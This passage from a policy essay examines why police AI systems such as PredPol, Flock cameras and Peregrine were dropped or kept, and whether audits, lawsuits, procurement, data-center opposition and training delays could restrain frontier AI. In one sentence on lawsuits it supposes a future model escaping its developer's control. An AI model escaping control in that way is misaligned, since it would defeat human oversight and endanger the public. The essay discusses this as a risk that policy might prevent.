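Even a lasting local decision may leave the product in use elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues call this "reincarnation". When PredPol renamed itself Geolitica, it also changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". Vendors have little legal reason to withdraw a product that has caused trouble. When Arkansas lost in court over an algorithm that cut disabled people's home care, the state paid the $460,000 settlement and the outside organization that developed the algorithm paid nothing.

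The same pattern appears outside policing. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), the main study of abandonment since Johnson's, excluded some apparent endings because the system had come back or continued elsewhere. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept operating in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance program and appointed a new board to oversee it years later.

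When a city drops its plate-reader vendor, a competitor usually takes over. Diaz (2026), in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, reported that privacy experts considered the alternatives no better than Flock. Denver's contract with Axon is an improvement in one respect, because it keeps outside agencies from searching the city's data, but the cameras still record every passing car.

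But a city can also drop a vendor without replacing it. Tempe, which had tried out Axon's cameras, shut off all 33 of its Flock readers in August 2026 and said it would not hire another company, according to *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026). A decision to keep the cameras can also be reversed. In December 2025, San Diego's council voted to keep Flock, but eleven months later it voted unanimously to shut the cameras off, according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA.

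### Accountability or commercial failure?

Perhaps these systems were simply bad products that police would have dropped anyway. If so, campaigners and auditors are getting credit for commercial failure.

PredPol best supports this view. Police in other cities gave it up without a local campaign, and Los Angeles would probably have done so eventually. The benefits of Chicago's list, PRECOBS and HART were also too small or unproven to justify their costs. Pittsburgh's pilot supports only half of the objection, because its money ran out even though its test results were promising.

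Flock is the best example of cities dropping a technology that police mostly wanted to keep. Investors also still valued the company highly after several cities had left. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that four times as many places left in August as in July. A decline in the cameras' quality can't explain such a fast increase. The backlash also came before Flock's job cuts and probably contributed to them.

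The objection also fails for ShotSpotter in Chicago, which the police superintendent and most of the council wanted to keep, and for the New Orleans ban, which police opposed. It does not fit Pasco County, where the sheriff had no vendor and continued the visits after a damaging investigation. LASER is a mixed case, because it had no proven benefit but the department began to drop it only under public pressure.

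So commercial failure explains much of the decline of prediction software and very little of what happened to cameras, gunshot sensors and face searches.

A police department may not notice that a system doesn't work, because crime rises and falls for many other reasons and a grant may be paying for it. Neither PredPol in Los Angeles nor Chicago's list ended quickly. Both lasted longer than any of the Flock contracts in the table, though partly because those contracts began too recently to have lasted as long.

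Audits can shorten that delay, and campaigners can use the results. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a study of AI regulation in the United States, describes how some opponents of predictive policing shifted their argument from bias to ineffectiveness. Poor performance and public pressure can both explain why a deployment ended, because campaigners can make poor performance harder for officials to ignore.

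Official explanations are not conclusive evidence of why a deployment ended. Money is a convenient reason to give, as the end of PredPol in Los Angeles showed. Chappidi and Singh describe a similar case in which Stanford University withdrew the language model Alpaca after criticism that it produced misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost. But Johnson and colleagues suspect that some organizations that publicly cited harm also had financial motives. Researchers who rely on public statements could therefore overcount either cost or harm as a cause.

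### The cases nobody records

All of these studies depend on endings that someone noticed. Unlike a cancellation after a scandal, a subscription that a police chief quietly lets expire usually doesn't make the news.

Chappidi and Singh's results show how large this distortion can be. They studied 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and surveyed people who work on AI. Survey respondents reported 17 cases, including five systems they thought their organizations should have abandoned but did not.

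| Factor | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 89 percent | 18 percent |
| Limited money, time or expertise | 4 percent | 53 percent |

The two groups are not directly comparable, because most of the database's systems were already in use, while many in the survey were never deployed. The sample of 17 cases is also very small. Still, the gap suggests that public records greatly understate how often ordinary problems end a system. The ranking above also relies on public records, so it may overstate the role of press exposure and campaigns and understate that of lost funding.

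Systems that survive criticism are even harder to count. Redden and colleagues found that most governments did not publish a list of the automated systems they used. A few cities, including Amsterdam and Helsinki, had registers, but a register of systems in use does not show which ones kept running after an audit or a protest.

As a result, estimates of how often systems end vary enormously with the list a researcher starts from:

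| Group | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies in The Markup's PredPol data, by late 2021 | 25 of 38 | 66 percent |
| Campaigns studied by Johnson and colleagues | 24 of 40 | 60 percent |
| Entries in Chappidi and Singh's incident database | 91 of 2,109 | 4 percent |
| Flock's customers, by late August 2026 | 214 of about 5,200 | 4 percent |

None of these figures measures a campaign's chance of success. Many Flock customers never faced organized opposition, and the incident database may miss systems that ended quietly after the news coverage stopped. Johnson and colleagues looked for campaigns that had left a long public trail.

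Flock could provide a much better test, because thousands of communities bought much the same product and many now have to decide whether to renew. Researchers could follow all the customers in one state and record which had an audit, a press investigation or a campaign before the decision. Secure Justice already logs the places that leave, but someone would also have to log those that renew.

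## Whether these mechanisms could work against more capable AI

The systems cities have dropped so far were fairly simple. PredPol ranked squares on a map, and Flock's cameras mainly recorded passing cars. Police are now buying AI that drafts reports and searches many kinds of records at once. Meanwhile, a few companies are building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Cities can still refuse police AI in much the way they refused Flock, although some vendors are making it more expensive to leave. Cities have very little influence over frontier models beyond delaying the data centers that run them.

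### The conditions behind the reversals

Most of the deployments that ended met several of these conditions:

- A public body had bought the system or agreed to use it, so an official could end the arrangement. Nobody in New Orleans's government could cancel Project NOLA's private cameras.
- People could see the system or find out about it. Flock's cameras stand on poles, and its logs record each search. Palantir's software lasted six years in New Orleans partly because council members had never heard of it.
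- The benefits were doubtful. This was true of most of the prediction software but much less true of the cameras.
- Critics could name people the system had harmed, such as the families in Pasco County.
- Leaving was cheap, as it was with PredPol.

No reversal needed all five conditions. Cities stopped using Flock even though its cameras clearly helped detectives, and Chicago ended its list although no victim of it had become well known. But a system that meets none of the conditions would probably be very hard to remove.

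### When a system works well

Critics attacked PredPol largely for failing and Flock largely for what its network could do. The difference matters more as AI improves.

The objection that a product doesn't work weakens as the product improves. Santa Cruz's ban on predictive policing allows the council to lift it if the council finds the technology scientifically valid and unbiased. When RAND reported poor results from an earlier model in Chicago, the city's police pointed to a newer one. If a city rejects an AI tool only because it makes mistakes, the vendor is likely to return with a more accurate version.

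An objection based on power gets stronger as the system improves, because a plate-reader network that reliably finds a murderer's car will also reliably find anyone else's. San Francisco's facial recognition ban rests on this kind of objection. The ACLU took a similar position on plate readers in September 2026, telling a Senate hearing that banning them altogether was the best protection for privacy.

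But this objection is harder to win with, because officials have to give up a real benefit to prevent a harm that may never occur. Cities left Flock in large numbers only after reporters and auditors had exposed abuses. Where police already rely on a tool, opponents seem to need evidence of misuse as well as an argument about what could go wrong.

### Police reports drafted by AI

Report-writing software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft that the officer corrects and signs. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes one such product, ReportAI from the software company Mark43. Police also use AI to sort through surveillance video, jail calls and social media records.

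The benefit is uncertain. *No Man's Hand*, a 2024 paper by Ian Adams and colleagues, reports a randomized trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, in which Axon's Draft One did not help officers write reports faster. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so that result may be out of date.

The main risk is that the model's mistake in a police report becomes evidence. Prosecutors rely on these reports when they decide whether to file charges, and by the time of a trial an officer may remember the report better than the event. If nobody kept the model's first draft, a defense lawyer cannot tell which words came from the model.

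States have begun to regulate police use of AI to write reports. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police to disclose that AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft for as long as the final version. Utah passed a disclosure law in 2025. Both laws are repairs that make errors easier to find, and they also make the use of AI more visible. Residents can't see police using a report-writing model, so without a disclosure rule even the defendant might not know that police had used one.

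### Durham, North Carolina, and Peregrine

Durham, North Carolina, had the chance to refuse an AI search system before its police depended on it. (Its police are unrelated to the English force that used HART.) In late 2025 the department asked for a contract of about $500,000 with Peregrine Technologies, whose chief executive, Nick Noone, used to work at Palantir.

Peregrine's software combines records such as 911 calls, warrants and evidence files so that an officer can search them together and map the results. Police chief Patrice Andrews compared it to an internal Google search and said it would use only data the department already had, according to Axios' *Durham police seek contract with Peregrine for real-time digital crime center* (2025). She later told the council that it "is not surveillance technology."

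Her description leaves out what changes when police combine their records, a step that Germany's constitutional court treated as a separate intrusion. Peregrine also offered a "safety flagging" tool that used historical data to forecast future activity, according to a city information sheet cited in 9th Street Journal's *Residents slam police software contract, citing data privacy concerns* (2026). The company said its AI features were optional, but a council that thought it was approving a search engine could also have ended up with prediction software.

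Many of the objections concerned the federal government. Council member Javiera Caballero told Axios that she was not worried about how local police would use Peregrine, but that "we cannot trust our federal officials". Peregrine replied that it had no contract with ICE and that its platform would not make the city's data easier to obtain by legal means. Police in Charlottesville, Virginia, had backed out of a Peregrine contract in 2025 over similar fears.

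On February 2, 2026, the Durham City Council unanimously took the Peregrine contract off its agenda and sent it back to city staff without a timetable (9th Street Journal, *City council nixes Peregrine policing software contract*). Council member Chelsea Cook said staff had heard from "an overwhelming majority on council" who did not want to proceed (Bae, 2026, *Durham City Council rejects police tech proposal*). Mayor Leonardo Williams had said in January that he would vote "heck yes", but now he also had concerns about federal overreach. Nobody had to show that Peregrine had harmed anyone in Durham, and the council was not taking anything away from police, who were not using it yet.

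Four months later, on June 1, the council voted six to one for something larger, a $16 million, eight-year contract with Axon, according to Government Technology's *New Police Tech Contract Ignites Privacy Debate in Durham, N.C.* The deal includes six drones that fly to emergencies, AI transcription, and Fusus, a platform that puts live video and officers' locations on one map. Enlace Latino NC's *More drones cameras and artificial intelligence* reported that license plate reading, which comes with some of Axon's cameras, also appeared in the price quotation.

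Fusus mainly combines video and Peregrine mainly combines records, so Fusus is not a full substitute. Police said Fusus was not a real-time crime center and that transcription was the only AI in the contract. Opponents thought the council was accepting much of what it had just refused.

Bundling Fusus with other equipment probably affected the vote. The Axon contract also renewed the body cameras and Tasers that Durham's police had used since 2019, so a council member who disliked Fusus would have had to vote against those as well. Only Nate Baker voted against the contract, and Cook and Caballero, who had both opposed Peregrine, voted for it. Later in June the city adopted rules on surveillance purchases, data sharing and the use of city data to train AI, as *N.C. City Sets Strict Limits on Police Drones, Cameras and Surveillance Data* (2026) reports.

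Durham's refusal did not noticeably slow Peregrine. Around June, the company raised $250 million at a $6.8 billion valuation, according to Firstenberg (2026) in *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software*. Such software has also attracted less attention than Flock's cameras. Anderson (2026) reported in *Flock is catching flak* that experts consider some of these other tools more worrying.

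### The Border Patrol's "suspicious" drivers

The US Border Patrol uses AI to choose drivers for police to stop. Its software scans the agency's plate reader records and flags some vehicles as suspicious because of where they have driven. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) argues that software now creates the grounds for a stop, where officers used to need evidence of wrongdoing.

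Other Border Patrol units, called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, look at people's financial activity. One of them picked out Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana. Local police stopped him, supposedly for an obstructed license plate, and charged him with drunk driving. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens' Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026) reports that he learned about the team only from a government document he received during his court case.

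Few drivers get such a document. A driver warned for a minor violation has no reason to suspect that software was involved, so most people affected cannot complain about it or sue. Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025) gives the example of Alek Schott, whom a sheriff's deputy stopped near San Antonio for allegedly drifting out of his lane. Dashcam video later showed that he had not. Officers kept him at the roadside for more than an hour and found nothing in his truck.

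Even rare errors would affect many drivers when software analyzes millions of license plate scans. In a drug case in Westchester County, New York, police used AI to analyze two years of driving patterns. Schneier's *Applying AI to License Plate Surveillance* reports that the county's 480 cameras scanned more than 16 million plates a week. If software wrongly flagged one scan in 100,000, it would produce about 160 false flags a week.

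A city cannot cancel a federal program. But the Border Patrol often needs local police to make the stop, so a city or county could tell its officers not to stop a car only because it was flagged. It could also deny federal agencies access to its own plate reader data, as Denver now does.

### Bans and software updates

Most local bans name a technology, so they may not cover an old system that gains new abilities from AI. The table lists four rules from earlier cases alongside uses they would probably miss.

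| Rule | What it restricts | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban | Identifying people by their faces | Searching video for someone by their clothes |
| Oakland's ban | Forecasting where crime will happen or who will be connected to it | AI that searches past records or drafts reports |
| Florida's highway order | Plate readers on state highways | AI analysis of plate data from local roads |
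| Article 5 of the EU's AI Act | Predicting crime from a person's profile alone | Scores that police combine with evidence from an investigation |

Flock has already added such abilities. Its marketing suggests searching for people by vague descriptions such as "woman with red handbag", according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*. In July 2025 it was beginning to offer police a tool that flags suspicious patterns of movement, as Stanley (2025) reported in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*. The tool analyzes data from Flock's existing cameras. A rival, Rekor, advertises that police can install its pattern-finding software on cameras they already have, according to beSpacific's *AI Watches Millions Of Cars Daily*.

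A vendor may change a system without asking. Berkeley, California, has a surveillance oversight ordinance. But according to a draft letter in the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Regular Meeting Agenda Packet* (2026), Flock switched on a statewide search tool there in July 2025, and other agencies then searched the city's data for immigration purposes.

Rules about what police do are less likely to become outdated than rules about particular products. *Audit Recommends New Guardrails for Seattle Police Surveillance Tools* (2026) reports that an independent audit of Seattle's police recommended in November 2026 that officers get a warrant before using the city's real-time crime center to track someone. A rule like that would apply whether the tracking relied on faces, clothes or cars. Oakland's ordinance instead requires a new vote before police use an existing system in a way the council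 has not approved, but someone still has to notice when an update makes a new use possible.

### The price of leaving

Baltimore shows how expensive leaving a vendor can become. In 2016, after Freddie Gray's death in police custody, the city hired Axon to supply body cameras for $11.6 million over five years. Later additions raised the total to $46 million. In May 2026 the city proposed a new $153 million contract that would run until 2036 and add virtual-reality training and drones. According to a city memo quoted in *Baltimore to spend a record amount on new police technology* (Reutter, 2026), a key reason for staying with Axon was that changing vendors would require "a complete hardware overhaul".

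Axon says the contract would save Baltimore at least $7 million a year, partly through bundling. That may be true, but bundling would make it harder to drop any single part. The Berkeley board's draft letter raised the same concern about buying cameras, plate readers and drones from Flock. The letter said a single vendor could simplify training and support, but that the city would lose bargaining power once switching became disruptive. A council can limit this problem by buying AI features separately and keeping the right to cancel each one.

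### Buyers, auditors and plaintiffs against frontier models

Procurement gives a city little power over frontier models. A big city can seriously hurt a police vendor by ending its contract, but frontier developers sell to businesses and the public around the world. A city can stop its own staff from using a model, which may be sensible, but this would barely affect the developer.

Lawsuits are also poorly suited to more capable AI. Robert Williams's case against Detroit took four years to settle, and a developer might release several new models in that time. Courts can make companies pay for past harm, and that prospect may make them more careful. But if a future model escapes its developer's control or helps someone build a weapon, nobody can sue over the injury until it is too late to prevent it.

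Audits have more promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Los Angeles's inspector general had comparable access to police records when auditing LASER and PredPol.

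An auditor without power can still be ignored, as RAND was in Chicago. Amodei therefore also wants the government to be able to block a model's release or training if the risk is unacceptable. Eli Lifland supports this on behalf of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). But he expects disputes over individual decisions, because the science of assessing these risks is still weak. An auditor of a frontier model would also have to weigh a danger that is hard to measure against large, obvious benefits, which prediction software lacked.

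### Federal preemption in December 2026

States could impose their own rules, but the federal government has been trying to stop them. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), EPIC, the privacy group that opposed repeal in New Orleans, has contested each federal attempt since then and maintains that no president or agency can erase a state law.

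Congress can override state laws, but it has struggled to agree on how. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In exchange, the largest developers would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

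These proposals threaten state rules for AI developers more than they threaten cities' bans and rollbacks of police technology. The June draft was about AI development, whereas a city that declines to renew a contract is acting as a customer. The 2025 executive order also recommended that federal legislation not override state rules on data centers or on governments' own purchase and use of AI. State laws like Louisiana's Act 399, on immigration enforcement, are the more immediate threat to those bans and rollbacks.

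### Local power over data centers

Frontier models need enormous data centers, which need land, electricity and usually a local permit. So towns have far more influence over AI's supply of computing power than over the models.

| Period in 2026 | Projects that local opposition blocked or delayed | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June | 45 | $68 billion |

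The first-quarter figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, which found about as much disruption in those three months as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported the second-quarter figures. Data Center Watch sells some of its research on these political risks, so it benefits if developers take the opposition seriously.

Governments have also started to act before a developer arrives. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one. New York has since launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, and Cleveland has paused new standalone data centers, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

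The totals overstate how much computing power AI companies have lost, because they combine cancelled projects with delayed ones and a developer who loses in one county can try another. Opposition is also not the only obstacle. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) reports that perhaps half the projects due to open in 2026 will be late, and that trouble getting electricity is a big reason. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports that investment was still rising in September.

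Most residents object to higher power bills, water use and the loss of land, although some also worry about jobs. A company could meet many of those objections by paying for its own power plant, and could then train whatever model it liked. Local opposition can therefore slow AI development, but it is a clumsy way to make a model safer.

### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

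The AI Futures Project estimates that the effect on the technology's overall progress will be small:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research |

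Six weeks may shrink to two or three days because Anthropic did not stop its research, and whatever its staff learn in the meantime can go into the later training run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and all these figures are very uncertain. The 14-day wait is a voluntary experiment by Anthropic, and the estimate assumes that it continues through the period of fastest progress. Amodei wants a law to require the longer wait.

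Anthropic has delayed its main product, so it is giving up more than IBM, Amazon and Microsoft did when they limited face recognition sales in 2020. But competitors can still keep going, as they could in 2020. Amodei argues that good practices spread because job candidates tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, and those companies then copy it. He believes this "Race to the Top" is strong, but the 2020 pauses are a discouraging precedent, since the specialist vendors did not join them. A legal requirement would at least bind every American developer.

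### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer or withdraw the model. It loses that option if it publishes the weights, because anyone with suitable computers can then keep a copy, modify it and run it without the company's permission. Even limited sharing can have this result. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers.

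A police department could run a downloaded model on its own computers to search case files or write reports. There might then be no subscription to cancel, no vendor to pressure and no purchase for a council to review. A city could still forbid its officers to use the model, but the city would depend on the department to disclose that it had one. New Orleans's experience with outside face searches suggests that relying on disclosure is a weak safeguard.

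So the last good chance to restrain a downloadable model is before its developer releases it. Audits and waiting periods can work at that stage if they apply to every developer. But an American rule would not bind a Chinese company, and Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases.

### Technologies that societies declined

People have nevertheless held back from profitable or powerful technologies. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts lists human cloning, geoengineering and some genetic research as examples. Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common such restraint is, partly because a technology that nobody built is easy to forget. Studies of police software have the same problem, because they miss programs that ended quietly.

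AI Impacts also studied a few cases in detail, including nuclear power. In the United States, public opposition led to stricter regulation, which made reactors slower and more expensive to build, though the country never banned nuclear power outright. HART, the English police tool, seems to have ended in a similar way.

Nuclear power is a useful comparison for data centers, which are also large, expensive and dependent on local consent. It is less useful for a downloaded model, which someone can copy in secret. Human cloning is a weaker comparison still, because it never had nearly as many customers as AI. These examples weaken the claim that nobody can ever stop a tempting technology, but they don't show that anyone has stopped one that was already spreading as quickly as AI.

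### The cost of refusing

Restraint can also be a mistake. One of Grace's own examples is a rule that for about 30 years kept American researchers from testing strep A vaccines on people, while strep A killed roughly 500,000 people a year worldwide. A vaccine might not have worked, but the rule kept them from finding out.

Supporters of police AI make a similar argument. At the January meeting in Durham, Victoria Peterson told the council, "I'm tired of Black men being murdered in this community." Mayor Williams complained that most opponents of Peregrine did not live with that violence every day. He had a fair point about who bears the consequences of a refusal, since people in safer neighborhoods lose little by avoiding surveillance.

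The size of that loss is much less clear. Hinds's *The Unblinking Network* cites a study, commissioned by Flock and covering 123 police agencies, in which one additional camera per officer was associated with a 9.1 percent increase in the rate at which police solved crimes. A department with 500 officers would need 500 more cameras to match that, and agencies that buy many cameras may differ in other ways. Crime did not rise in Chicago after the city turned off ShotSpotter. A city can get better evidence by running a short trial with a comparison group and an end date, before police come to depend on the product.

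Another argument against restraint, that it only moves the technology elsewhere, is at most half true for police surveillance. Flock's rivals have picked up many of its customers, but a driver in a town without plate readers is better off there even if the next town has them.

Frontier models are different because a dangerous one could harm people even in places that had refused it. Amodei concludes that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland, by contrast, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If China refused, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.
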